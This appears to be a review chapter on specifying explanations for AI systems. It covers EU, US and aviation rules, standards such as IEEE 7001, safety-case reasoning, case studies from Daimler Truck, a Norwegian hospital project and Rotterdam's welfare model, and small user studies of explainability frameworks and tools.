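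### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and AI in products that already need independent safety approval, such as many medical devices. The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the EU to take the same requirements into account in new aviation rules.

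Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give its intended purpose, level of accuracy, known risks and measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output, and how well it performs for particular groups of people. An inspector can check whether each item is present. But because the instructions must cover explanation only "where applicable", a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs could still comply, as long as its users can interpret them in some other way.

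Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A hospital can easily check that a nurse is able to dismiss an alert, but it has to run a test to find out whether nurses interpret alerts correctly or rely on them too much. The Act doesn't specify such a test.

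Patients have a separate claim to an explanation. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) describes rights to an explanation under both the AI Act and data protection law, for automated or partly automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Under the AI Act, the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to listed uses, so a patient assessed by an emergency triage system may have it while a patient on a ward with a deterioration alert does not.

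As of December 2026, the duties on instructions, transparency and oversight have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but changes to the Act moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June. Other new rules began on 2 December 2026, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) noted, but they don't include these duties.

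### Medical devices

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review. Software that warns clinicians that a patient is deteriorating would therefore normally still be regulated as a device, even if it explained its warnings well.

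In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published shared principles on transparency in medical devices that use machine learning. The principles cover who needs information and why, what to tell them, and where, when and how to do so. They recommend explaining a device's logic when available, along with its performance, limitations and known gaps. A reviewer could use them to check a ward alert's screen and instructions for omissions, but they are recommendations and don't specify a result that the alert must achieve.

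The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors comes closer to a real test. It recommends that manufacturers have at least 15 people from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. If nurses and doctors use an alert differently, the manufacturer should test at least 15 of each. The FDA expects the manufacturer to investigate every serious error and decide whether a design change would prevent it, but it doesn't set a pass rate.

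Such a test, like a small interview study, is better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. If a confusing line misleads one nurse in ten, there is about a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15 nurses tested. But even if all 15 respond correctly, the true success rate could be as low as 82% at 95% confidence.

### Technical standards

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from the main international standards bodies for information technology, describes ways to meet different people's needs for explanation. An assessor could use it to ask why a developer chose a certain method for a certain audience. But it is a guide to approaches, so citing it does not show that an explanation works. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) deals more with documentation that an auditor can inspect,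 such as a record of a system's purpose and data sources.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an engineering association, is easier to test against. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, Level 1 requires information and Level 2 requires interactive training. At Level 3, users can ask why the system did what it just did, and at Level 4, they can ask what it would do in another situation. At Level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

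An assessor can determine a system's level by trying these functions, but a higher level isn't always better. A continuous explanation would distract a busy controller, and a fluent answer to "why did you do that?" can misstate the system's actual reasons.

### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in a form that others can challenge. For the air traffic adviser, the main claim might rest on three smaller ones: the AI rarely makes faulty proposals, controllers catch most of the faulty ones, and the service will notice if either stops being true. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and explanations have a different role in each.

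For the first claim, an explanation is evidence about the model. Developers can use it to check whether the model relies on something irrelevant, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. *Explainable AI* (2026) contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding" and argues that certifiers should have explanations as well as performance results, because test scores alone don't reveal biases or causes of failure. This is a proposal, and it depends on the explanations being correct.

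Explanations are much more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Suppose a fault affects one input in 1,000. Engineers who inspect the explanations for 100 randomly chosen inputs have about a 90% chance of seeing no affected input. They would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and even then the explanation might not reveal the fault. Explaining the whole model can avoid some of this sampling problem, but a simplified model of a network may leave out the rare behaviour that matters. EASA accordingly treats explanations as an addition to ordinary testing, and considers explainability impractical until developers have established confidence in the system's performance.

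The second claim uses the explanation as a safeguard, so the evidence for it is what controllers do with the explanation. The simulator trial and the replays of altered traffic in the example's written requirement would both provide such evidence. Without the replays, the safety case could rely on a safeguard that works only for the faults included in the trial.

For the third claim, the service can use the recordings that EASA requires to compare real operation with the assumptions behind the approval. If controllers stop opening explanations, or begin accepting proposals faster than anyone could read them, the trial results may no longer reflect how they work. Gigiu's proposal to put individual explanations in the NHS safety case would need similar follow-up.

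### Which fields the documents fix

The research frameworks share a chain that runs from user to acceptance test, and the table compares the documents with that chain. "US medical guidance" combines the FDA's human factors guidance with the transparency principles the FDA shares with Canada and Britain.

| Field | EASA, Issue 02 | AI Act | US medical guidance | IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Developer lists users, roles and expertise | Organisations using the system and staff overseeing it | Developer identifies the groups | Five set audiences |
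| Task and decision | Developer lists goals and tasks | Intended purpose of the system | Intended use and critical tasks | Open |
| Question | Developer defines the need for each output | How to interpret the output | Open | "Why?" and "what if?" at higher levels |
| Content | Examples | Set list for the instructions | Recommended list | Depends on the level |
| Form and timing | Developer sets both | Written instructions; display timing open | Developer decides | On request or continuous, by level |
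| Acceptance test | Whether users can judge the output; no pass mark | None for explanations | Simulated use, at least 15 per group; no pass rate | Whether the function exists |

EASA's requirements cover every field, including the task, which published design principles mostly neglect. Developers must list users' goals and tasks before they consider explanations, and document how they took users' input into account. The agency mostly specifies which questions developers must answer, not what the answers should be. The AI Act specifies more of what the instructions must contain, but a manufacturer could include everything on its list without studying what a nurse does when the alert goes off.

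### The missing threshold

None of these documents sets a numerical threshold for explanations. Two assessors can apply terms such as "clear and unambiguous" or "sufficiently transparent" to the same display and reach opposite conclusions, and practitioners also have trouble interpreting these terms. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that regulatory language invites ambiguity and that qualities such as explainability remain hard to measure. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that, in aviation, neither EASA's 2025 proposal nor the industry's draft standard ED-324 has a criterion for when the document governing an AI system is complete. A developer could therefore meet every explanation need on its list and still have left one off the list.

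Regulators can reply that the right threshold depends on the task, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the air traffic adviser makes 30 proposals an hour, and the service will tolerate one faulty proposal getting past a controller every 10,000 hours, or every 300,000 proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, controllers will see 300 faults and must catch 299 of them, or 99.7%. If only one in 100,000 is faulty, they will see three and must catch two, or about 67%. The same display could fail in the first case and pass easily in the second, so a single threshold for all of aviation would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

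The calculation also shows when an explanation is the wrong safeguard. Controllers would have to catch about 900 faulty proposals in a row to support a 99.7% detection rate with 95% confidence. Improving the AI or adding an independent check of flight paths would probably be easier.

But the reply justifies only the lack of a universal number, because a regulator could still make each developer calculate a pass mark from the safety target and write it down before the trial. EASA similarly requires developers to define their own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for in-service monitoring. None of its 19 explainability objectives contains such a requirement, so a developer can run the trial first and then decide what result is good enough.

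## Case studies of organisations that tried to specify explanations

Regulators mostly leave developers to decide what an explanation must contain and how well it must work. Case studies of three companies, a hospital and a city government show why these decisions are hard. Many of the obstacles are organisational, and some arise before anyone writes a requirement.

### Nine techniques at Daimler Truck

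*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, from July 2026, describes eight practitioners at Daimler Truck who tried to write explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist. This system helps prevent side collisions, and EU and UN rules require trucks to have it. The practitioners thought aloud while using nine standard techniques, three each for elicitation, specification (writing the requirements down) and validation (checking that they are the right ones). At each stage, they split into groups of two or three, and each group used one technique.

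| Stage | Technique | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People had different ideas of an explanation and no shared terms |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | Explanations got little attention, and a few people dominated |
| Elicitation | Task analysis | Participants couldn't tell where explanations belonged in the work |
| Specification | Structured natural language, or sentences in a set pattern | Requirements overlapped, varied in detail and were hard to test |
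| Specification | Use case diagrams, which show who uses each function | Needs that affect many functions didn't fit, and there were no acceptance criteria |
| Specification | Softgoal graphs, which map how qualities such as safety and transparency affect each other | The graphs were complex and required an early grasp of the whole system |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Requirements were too vague to measure |
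| Validation | Walkthroughs, in which a group goes through the document together | Requirements lacked detail and were hard to trace to their origin |
| Validation | Compliance checks | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their background and role. During brainstorming, they drifted towards more familiar subjects such as performance and safety. The researchers and participants then merged the results into one document, and new groups tried to turn it into precise requirements. These groups didn't know how to make the requirements measurable, and the requirements overlapped with others about transparency, fairness and accountability. During validation, participants often discussed whether the wording was clear rather than whether an explanation would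 help anyone understand the system or make a decision.

In an invented example, one engineer thinks of an explanation as a symbol that shows the driver there is a cyclist on the right. A second has in mind a log for investigating false alarms, and a third a document for the approval authority. All three could agree that "the system shall explain its warnings clearly", but not on how to test it. Testing the symbol requires drivers who have a second to react, while testing the log requires engineers and a recorded fault. Reviewers argue about the word "clearly" instead, but better wording won't help until the team decides who the explanation is for.

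Some of these difficulties may be due to who took part. The participants were all engineers or researchers, so even the structured user feedback apparently came from people who don't drive the trucks. No legal experts helped with the compliance checks. Only two people tried task analysis, which human-factors researchers recommend for this job, and neither had more than three years' experience with AI. Engineers write vague requirements about other things too. Because the participants didn't apply the same techniques to an ordinary requirement, such as how quickly a warning must appear, the study can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to explanations.

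These results are preliminary. The researchers still have to develop their own framework from them. They then plan to discuss the framework with the same practitioners in focus groups, but those discussions won't show whether it leads to better requirements.

### A hospital team that stopped asking

Developers in Norway also began with users who couldn't say what they needed, but made more progress. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of their work on a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need and showed them mock-ups, which produced nothing useful. They then tested the working system on nine infants with three clinicians, who saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment. At first, the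 developers deliberately left out explanations and waited for questions.

The first infant prompted no request for an explanation, because the clinicians and the system agreed that the risk was low. For the second, the system predicted a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then spent three days watching the clinicians work. During one disagreement, the clinicians replayed ten seconds of video until everyone agreed. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video, which let clinicians replay the high-risk parts and judge for themselves.

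Sporsem and colleagues call this an evaluative requirement, which specifies how people can compare the AI's output with their own assessment. EASA's definition of a relevant explanation is similar. However, the graph shows when the predicted risk was high but doesn't explain why. When clinicians replayed a high-risk stretch for the third infant, they noticed a clenched fist, which may have had nothing to do with the prediction. The researchers warn that clinicians could wrongly conclude that the system reasons as they do.

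For the eighth infant, the system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy after the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant again. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. They can usually diagnose it confidently only between the ages of one and two, so nobody knew yet whether the system was right or whether the graph had helped.

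Some workplaces are too dangerous for this kind of trial and error. For nuclear work, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers gave 16 people scenarios and asked what they would want to know. Scenarios are more concrete than a general question about what makes a good explanation, but they are still hypothetical.

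### The sociotechnical gap

The Norwegian developers could change their display whenever they learned something new. In a large company, the obstacle may be a contract or a disciplinary rule that no designer can change. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes such obstacles using the sociotechnical gap, Mark Ackerman's term from 2000 for the distance between what people need from a system at work and what the technology can support. The gap may never close completely, because people's needs keep changing and software is rigid. Ehsan and colleagues want designers to map it before they try to narrow it.

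The framework came from two projects. One concerned Kuro, a system that recommends prices to the sales staff of a large technology company. (Company and system names are pseudonyms.) Kuro was 90% accurate. It showed a confidence figure and the top three factors behind each price, but only 10% of sellers used it. Junior sellers felt unable to disagree with it, and senior ones thought they knew better. One seller asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and escalations. Kuro also treated each seller as working alone, although a team of five typically served each client.

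The sellers wanted to know what their colleagues had done with Kuro's advice. The researchers had the sellers record in a shared spreadsheet whether they accepted or rejected borderline prices, and why. Use of Kuro rose to 42%, then to 87% once the company displayed similar information beside each recommendation.

In a workshop at the company, 28 staff listed 19 topics that designers should consider and cut them to six. Three are technical: the data, the model and the explanations it generates. The other three are social: users' trust in the AI, their ability to act on its explanations, and conflicts between what the organisation values and what individuals expect. The participants were engineers, data scientists, managers and user researchers, so no seller helped to choose the topics. The researchers learned about the sellers' needs separately, through interviews and other exercises.

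The second project concerned a prototype that drew information about patients' mental health from their Facebook posts. Clinicians worried about liability if the posts showed a patient getting worse and nobody could act. They also worried that the prototype would create extra work and that patients would censor themselves once they knew clinicians were reading. The researchers sorted these concerns under the same six headings and proposed remedies, but didn't test them.

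Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework to Atlas, an AI system that helps a cybersecurity company's analysts decide which firewall ports to close. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only 2% of staff used it. The company had fired one analyst after she followed mistaken advice from the system. The researchers began with the analysts' reluctance to act and worked through the framework's other headings. They found that the company had bought the model from a vendor and couldn't inspect it. When managers learned this, they renegotiated liability with the vendor. The company also changed its training and showed analysts what colleagues had done with similar advice and how it had turned out. Within a month, 93% of staff were using Atlas.

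In this third project, the framework mainly helped the researchers trace a complaint to its causes. Someone redesigning only the explanation would have had no reason to look at the vendor's contract. In a later workshop, 23 participants praised the framework, but some wanted clearer guidance on who was responsible for each heading.

The rise in use is weaker evidence that the explanations improved. Analysts who use a system more may also follow its mistakes more often, and the researchers don't report whether decisions got better. The company changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. In 2021, Ehsan had already proposed showing colleagues' decisions, and the framework recommends this remedy, so it is unsurprising that the researchers chose it again. A record of colleagues' decisions shows how people have responded to the AI, but not how the AI reached its output.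 An analyst who sees that three colleagues accepted similar advice might check it less carefully.

Other researchers doubt that XAI can do much about the gap. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that XAI has fundamental flaws that understanding it better is unlikely to fix. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes more cautiously that adding explanations to a clinical system may not make it fit people's needs any better.

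### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, and it turned 315 inputs into a risk score. The model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019 but gave no reasons for its scores. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) assessed whether explanations could have made the model safer. The city declined an interview, so they relied on published documents, data and code.

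They use "safety-critical" in a broad sense that comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of people, organisations and machines. In this field, a hazard is an unsafe state of the whole system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise recommends looking beyond the model to the people who use it and the process it affects. A wrongful welfare investigation rarely injures anyone physically, but it can threaten the income that someone needs for food and rent. Buszydlik and colleagues identified five sources of hazards:

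- Some inputs were biased or inappropriate for judging people.
- Staff couldn't understand the scores well enough to correct them, and recipients couldn't challenge them.
- The city didn't tell recipients when a model had selected them.
- Recipients might complain late or not at all, because they depended on the benefits and couldn't easily argue with a model.
- The model could keep selecting people whom investigators had already cleared.

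The researchers think XAI could reasonably have reduced only two of these hazards, even with perfectly faithful explanations. These were apparently the ones involving misunderstood scores and complaints. Reducing the others required different changes, such as telling recipients about the model or limiting how often officials could investigate the same person.

The number of inputs severely limited the possible explanations. Staff could have used charts of how pairs of inputs jointly affect the score, but 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and looking at each chart for ten seconds would take about 137 hours. Even then, staff could miss the model's bias against single mothers, because it takes about five inputs to describe that group. There are some 25 billion ways to choose five inputs from 315. A simpler model built to imitate the original would not have matched it completely.

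For recipients, the researchers tried counterfactuals, but some of these changed as many as 70 inputs, too many for anyone to act on. The most influential input was age, which recipients couldn't change. Missed appointments were also among the top five inputs, so a few recipients could have received useful advice about those.

Even a simple formula is unreadable with 315 inputs, so using one would not have solved the problem. Amsterdam tried a more promising approach to screening welfare applications, using an explainable model with only 15 inputs, which form 105 pairs. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry states that the algorithm shows which data led it to flag an application.

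An explanation can show why a model flagged someone without making the model fair or accurate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an early test in which the city's model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. Investigations increased but were not much better at finding problems, and the city abandoned the model.

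### Which obstacles a framework could remove

The table compares the main obstacles at Daimler Truck, in the Atlas project and in Rotterdam.

| Obstacle | Case | Type | What a framework could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared idea of an explanation | Daimler Truck | Organisational | Make the team name a user and a decision first |
| Requirements nobody can test | Daimler Truck | Both | Ask for an acceptance criterion, which the team must still devise |
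| A model the company can't inspect | Atlas | Both | Reveal the problem before the company buys the model |
| Staff take the blame for the AI's mistakes | Atlas | Organisational | Bring it to managers' attention |
| Too many inputs to explain | Rotterdam | Technical | Encourage developers to use fewer inputs |
| Recipients don't know about the model | Rotterdam | Organisational | Include them among the people who need explanations |
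| Repeated investigations of the same people | Rotterdam | Organisational | Little, unless it covers the whole process |

A framework is most useful for catching questions a team has forgotten to ask. It can't supply staff time or give designers the authority to change a contract. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a company where data analysts help service technicians understand why the AI flagged something as unusual. Managers have to allow time for these conversations, so a requirement that covered only the software would leave out part of the explanation. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, similarly argues that people as well as software should help make an AI system's behaviour clear.

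Case studies can show how specifications fail, because researchers can trace how a vague idea becomes a vague requirement and then an argument about wording. Like small interview studies, they can't show how often this happens. A company whose explanations work well has less reason to invite researchers in. The company behind Kuro recruited one of the researchers because its sellers were ignoring the system, and Rotterdam's model was already notorious when Buszydlik and colleagues chose it.

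These cases also cannot show that a framework would have prevented the failures. Once a project has failed, it is easy to find a heading that might have helped the team notice the problem. Even if a framework had required the engineers at Daimler Truck to name the user, they could have entered "drivers, engineers and authorities" and still written the same vague requirement.

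## Tests of frameworks with designers and requirements engineers

An experiment might show whether a framework would have saved a failed project, which researchers can't tell in hindsight. They can compare what people produce with and without the framework, either by giving it to only some of them or by having the same people work without it and then with it. Several studies have done at least part of this. They cover stages from finding out what needs explaining to designing the display, and most concern everyday software in which a poor explanation does little harm.

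### Finding out what needs explaining

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of asking employees of a German IT consulting company what they wanted explained in their personnel management software. The researchers ran two focus groups of six people, interviewed 18 people and analysed 188 survey responses.

They also tested a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of thing people may want explained, such as how the system behaves, how to operate it or how it handles private data. One focus group and nine interviewees used the list from the start. The other focus group and nine interviewees talked freely before seeing the list, and the survey followed the same order. The table shows how many distinct needs were found with each method. The last column shows the total from free discussion and the list combined, per hour of participants'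 and moderators' time.

| Method | Free discussion only | Free discussion, then the list | List from the start | Distinct needs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 19 | 27 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 96 | 133 | 105 | 11.5 |
| Survey | 327 | 364 | Not tested | 9.3 |

Interviews yielded the most needs per hour, and the survey yielded the most overall. Focus groups did badly per hour, perhaps because only one of the six participants can talk at a time. The hours cover only the sessions, not preparing questions or sorting answers.

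The evidence on the list is harder to interpret. Among the interviewees who talked freely first, the total rose from 96 to 133 after they saw the list. It could not have fallen, because the researchers kept the first 96 and added whatever came next. These interviewees also had more time and some extra questions. A group that kept talking freely for the same time would have shown how much of the increase was due to the list.

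Comparing the two sets of interviewees avoids this problem. Those who first talked freely named an average of 14.8 distinct needs, compared with 11.7 for those who had the list from the start. However, each set had only nine people, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. Some people ask for much more than others, as in the hospital project that Liao and colleagues described, so a few talkative people could produce much of the gap. It is also unclear whether both sets had equal time. One part of the study reports about 20 minutes for the introduction and discussion in each set, while another reports average interview lengths of 12 and 16 minutes.

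The checklist helped people think of things they had overlooked, a modest but believable benefit. The nine interviewees who talked freely raised no security or privacy needs until they saw the list, and then raised three.

A longer list of needs isn't necessarily better, though. Of the 133 needs, 16 concerned missing features, which an explanation can't supply. The researchers also excluded survey responses such as "I have no needs", which is reasonable when counting needs, but a hospital deciding whether to add another line to an alert would want to know how many nurses gave that answer. One engineer did most of the sorting, and nobody measured how much a second person would have agreed about which needs were distinct.

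For safety-critical work, the most useful result may be how little the interviews and the survey overlapped. With the list added after free discussion, 105 needs came up only in the interviews, and only 25 came up in both. The 188 survey responses did not include most of the needs that nine interviewees mentioned. A team that used only one method would collect many needs but have little idea which ones it had missed.

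### Writing the requirement

The practitioners in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* struggled to turn such needs into measurable requirements. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi and colleagues present a guideline for this step, which they built into a tool. The guideline lists ten properties of a good requirement, such as allowing only one interpretation, dealing with only one thing and including a way to check it.

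Twenty practitioners helped choose the properties by rating a longer list. They ranked correctness among the most important, but the researchers left it out because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what the user needs. This makes sense for a writing guide, but it means the guide can't ensure that a requirement is useful. For example, "When the alert goes off, the display shall show the patient's age within two seconds" is clear and easy to test but would be little use to a nurse.

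An engineer enters a user's complaint, such as an app review, into the tool. A language model drafts a requirement, scores it from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests improvements, which the engineer can accept or ignore. The tool used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those available in late 2026. A newer model might write better drafts, but it would still have to guess what a user meant by a vague complaint.

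Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. Their average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.049, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the tool had no effect. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated a reduction of about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 57%.

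All participants wrote by hand first, so some of the time saved may have come from practice. Having half of them start with the tool would have balanced this out. The tool also saved only 26 seconds per requirement, so a team writing 50 requirements would save about 22 minutes, which is little compared with the work of finding out what users need.

The participants also followed the guideline when writing by hand, so the study compares the guideline plus a tool with the guideline alone. It can't show whether either is better than no guideline.

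### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

Eighteen software developers then rated how much each requirement would help them implement it and how well written it was, both on a scale from −3 to +3. The median rating for helpfulness was 1.5 for the handwritten requirements and 2 for those written with the tool. The median for writing quality was 1 for both. The two sets of requirements did not differ significantly on either rating (p = 0.351 for helpfulness and p = 0.802 for writing quality).

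These results are compatible with equal quality, but with so few raters they may also be compatible with a substantial difference. Suppose 70% of all developers would prefer the handwritten versions. If researchers asked 18 developers to vote for one or the other, at least 14 would have to agree for the result to be statistically significant. That would happen only about one time in three, so the researchers would usually miss a clear preference. Obaidi and colleagues used a test that also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, which makes it more sensitive than counting votes, but 18 raters is still few.

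To show that the tool does not reduce quality, the study would have needed to set an acceptable loss in advance and collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. The paper presents its results as evidence of faster writing rather than better requirements.

The ratings also measure only how the requirements looked to developers, who did not have to build anything from them. One of the two lowest-rated requirements from the tool asked for correct quantities of juice in a shopping list and suggested copying the iPhone version of the app. This is a request for a bug fix, unrelated to explanations. The other was the vague requirement about a mathematics app's interface. The engineer had the guideline and the tool's checks in both cases, but they did not prevent the faults.

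### Wording the explanation

A companion study, *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar tool for writing the explanations themselves. Its guideline came from published research, three interviews and a survey of 17 people. It recommends short, relevant and clearly structured text at about a newspaper's reading level and advises against jokes, emojis and advertising.

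Six practitioners at one company replied to real complaints from app reviews, writing three explanations by hand and three with the tool. The researchers gave them the facts in bullet points, so the two versions differed mainly in wording. Seventeen users then rated 12 pairs, for 204 comparisons in total, and preferred the tool's version in 117, the handwritten version in 54 and neither in 33. Median satisfaction, again on a scale from −3 to +3, was 2 with the tool and 1 without it, a significant difference (p = 0.003). The practitioners wrote 24% faster with the tool, but that difference was not significant.

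This is the clearest sign in these studies that a framework can lead to explanations that readers consider better. However, the tool combined the guideline with a language model, and the model alone might have pleased users just as much.

In one study, people writing by hand had a guideline, and raters saw no clear difference in quality between their work and the tool's output. In the other, the writers apparently had no guideline, and raters clearly favored the tool's output. This pattern would fit a useful guideline, but the studies used different texts, raters and questions, so it is only a reason to run a proper comparison.

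Satisfaction is also a risky measure for safety-critical work. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred a language model's answers to programming questions for their style, even though the answers often contained mistakes. In their own study, the bullet points largely prevented this problem. An AI system's explanation has no such safeguard unless someone checks it against the model. A guideline that makes every explanation read well could therefore make false ones more convincing.

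### Designers who revised their own work

Tests of frameworks for designing explanation interfaces are usually weaker than these, because the frameworks' developers mostly ask designers for their opinions. Liao and colleagues report positive feedback on their question-driven process from designers and AI engineers who had helped to develop it. *iSee* (2024) presents a platform that recommends explanation strategies based on earlier cases, and uses X-ray image classification as an example. Six people who had designed, developed or managed AI systems judged whether the platform was useful and easy to use. Four were proficient or expert in XAI, so the group may have needed less help than a typical product team.

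Ten people from a technology company, including product designers and researchers, tested XAIR, the 2023 framework for augmented reality. None had worked on the framework. Each designed explanations for smart glasses that recommend recipes when the wearer opens the fridge. In one scenario, the wearer wanted to check that a recipe suited a new high-protein diet. In the other, the glasses mistook steak for salmon.

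The participants spent ten minutes on each case using their own judgement. They then learned about XAIR and spent another ten minutes on each. Nine of the ten changed their designs and preferred the new versions. The tenth kept her design because it already agreed with the framework.

Every participant worked first without XAIR and then with it. Most designers will find something to improve if they get another ten minutes, particularly after a researcher gives them a list of things to consider. The study had no comparison group that got the same extra time with no framework, or with only a blank sheet headed "when, what and how", so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement was due to XAIR's eight guidelines. The participants also judged their own work, knowing which version the researchers hoped they would prefer.

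The revised designs were similar in when they explained and, to a large extent, in what they explained. The developers took this as a sign that XAIR guides people effectively. The similarity suggests that the guidelines influenced the designs, but designers who follow a wrong guideline will all make the same mistake.

XAIR's advice on timing could be one of these mistakes in a control room. By default, the system waits for the user to ask for an explanation. It offers one automatically only if the user has attention to spare and is also surprised, unfamiliar with the output or dealing with an uncertain model. If the AI in the two-minute air traffic example were confident in its faulty proposal, the controller, who is busy and has no reason yet to be surprised, would not see the line about flight C without asking. XAIR was written for everyday use, where an error might mean a bad recipe, and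 the default may suit that purpose. But a positive result in a kitchen does not show that the default is safe in a control room.

### Users who never saw the earlier designs

XAIR's developers then built one participant's revised design for each recipe case and tested them with 12 other people. Each person used the glasses both with explanations and with recommendations alone. They strongly preferred the explanations, especially when the glasses misidentified the steak as salmon, and rated the system as easier to understand and more trustworthy with them. The two designs scored 86 and 80 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

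The comparison was between some explanation and none, so it supports the claim that people like explanations but not the claim that XAIR leads to better ones. Testing the second claim would have required showing users the designs from before and after the designers used the framework. The developers decided against this because the designers had already said they preferred their later versions, but a user test is meant to check whether users share that preference.

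The ten participants each made one design for each of the two cases, 20 in total, but users saw only two of them. Even a much larger user test of those two would reveal little about the other 18. The questionnaire measured what people thought of the system, not whether the explanations helped them notice its mistake. The mistake was fairly easy to spot with the steak in front of them.

### A method for avoiding misplaced trust

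In *C-XAI*, Naiseh (2021) tried a framework on prescription screening, a safety-critical task in which an AI system advises a doctor or pharmacist on whether a prescription suits a patient. C-XAI is a method for designing interfaces that help people calibrate their trust, or adjust it to how reliable the system is.

In earlier studies with medical experts, Naiseh found that people often skipped explanations or misapplied them. C-XAI therefore treats the explanation itself as a source of risk. A team works through these steps:

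1. Identify the tasks that people share with the AI, and what they need explained in each.
2. Describe the explanation method on a set of forms, including who can understand it and whether it reflects the model truthfully.
3. List the ways in which people might skip or misapply the explanation, for example because it looks complicated or because they are in a hurry.
4. Choose design features to reduce those risks, such as highlighting, training or a deliberate delay.
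5. Test the result by measuring what people do, including how often they follow the AI and how often they make the right decision.

The last step is better than anything in the other design frameworks tested here because it measures decisions rather than self-reported trust. It is unclear whether the rest of the method leads to designs that do well on this step.

Six experts first reviewed the forms. Fourteen people then took part in two design sessions, each with a mix of doctors or pharmacists, designers, psychologists, AI experts and requirements engineers. They worked with LIME, which, like SHAP, estimates how much each input affected an output. The participants expected even expert doctors to struggle with its scores, so they suggested describing a contribution of 0.75 as "high" and highlighting only inputs that contributed at least 30%.

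The second suggestion can make an explanation easier to read but less complete. If contributions are shares of the total, at most three inputs can reach 30%. If the AI rejected a prescription for many small reasons, the display might highlight nothing.

The design team tested its prototype on ten prescriptions with three people who had used such tools before. The risk forms had led the team to require a tutorial, but the users didn't want to study it before starting work, so the team moved it to a separate page. This useful finding came from ordinary user testing, not from the forms.

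The team recorded how often users followed the AI and how often they decided correctly, but Naiseh does not report the figures, explaining that the aim was to evaluate the method's guidance and the communication between team members, not the prototype. Participants were mostly positive about the guidance and communication. However, one said that "we still cannot assure that these designs would work" in practice, and five warned that the paperwork could grow quickly with more tasks and explanation methods.

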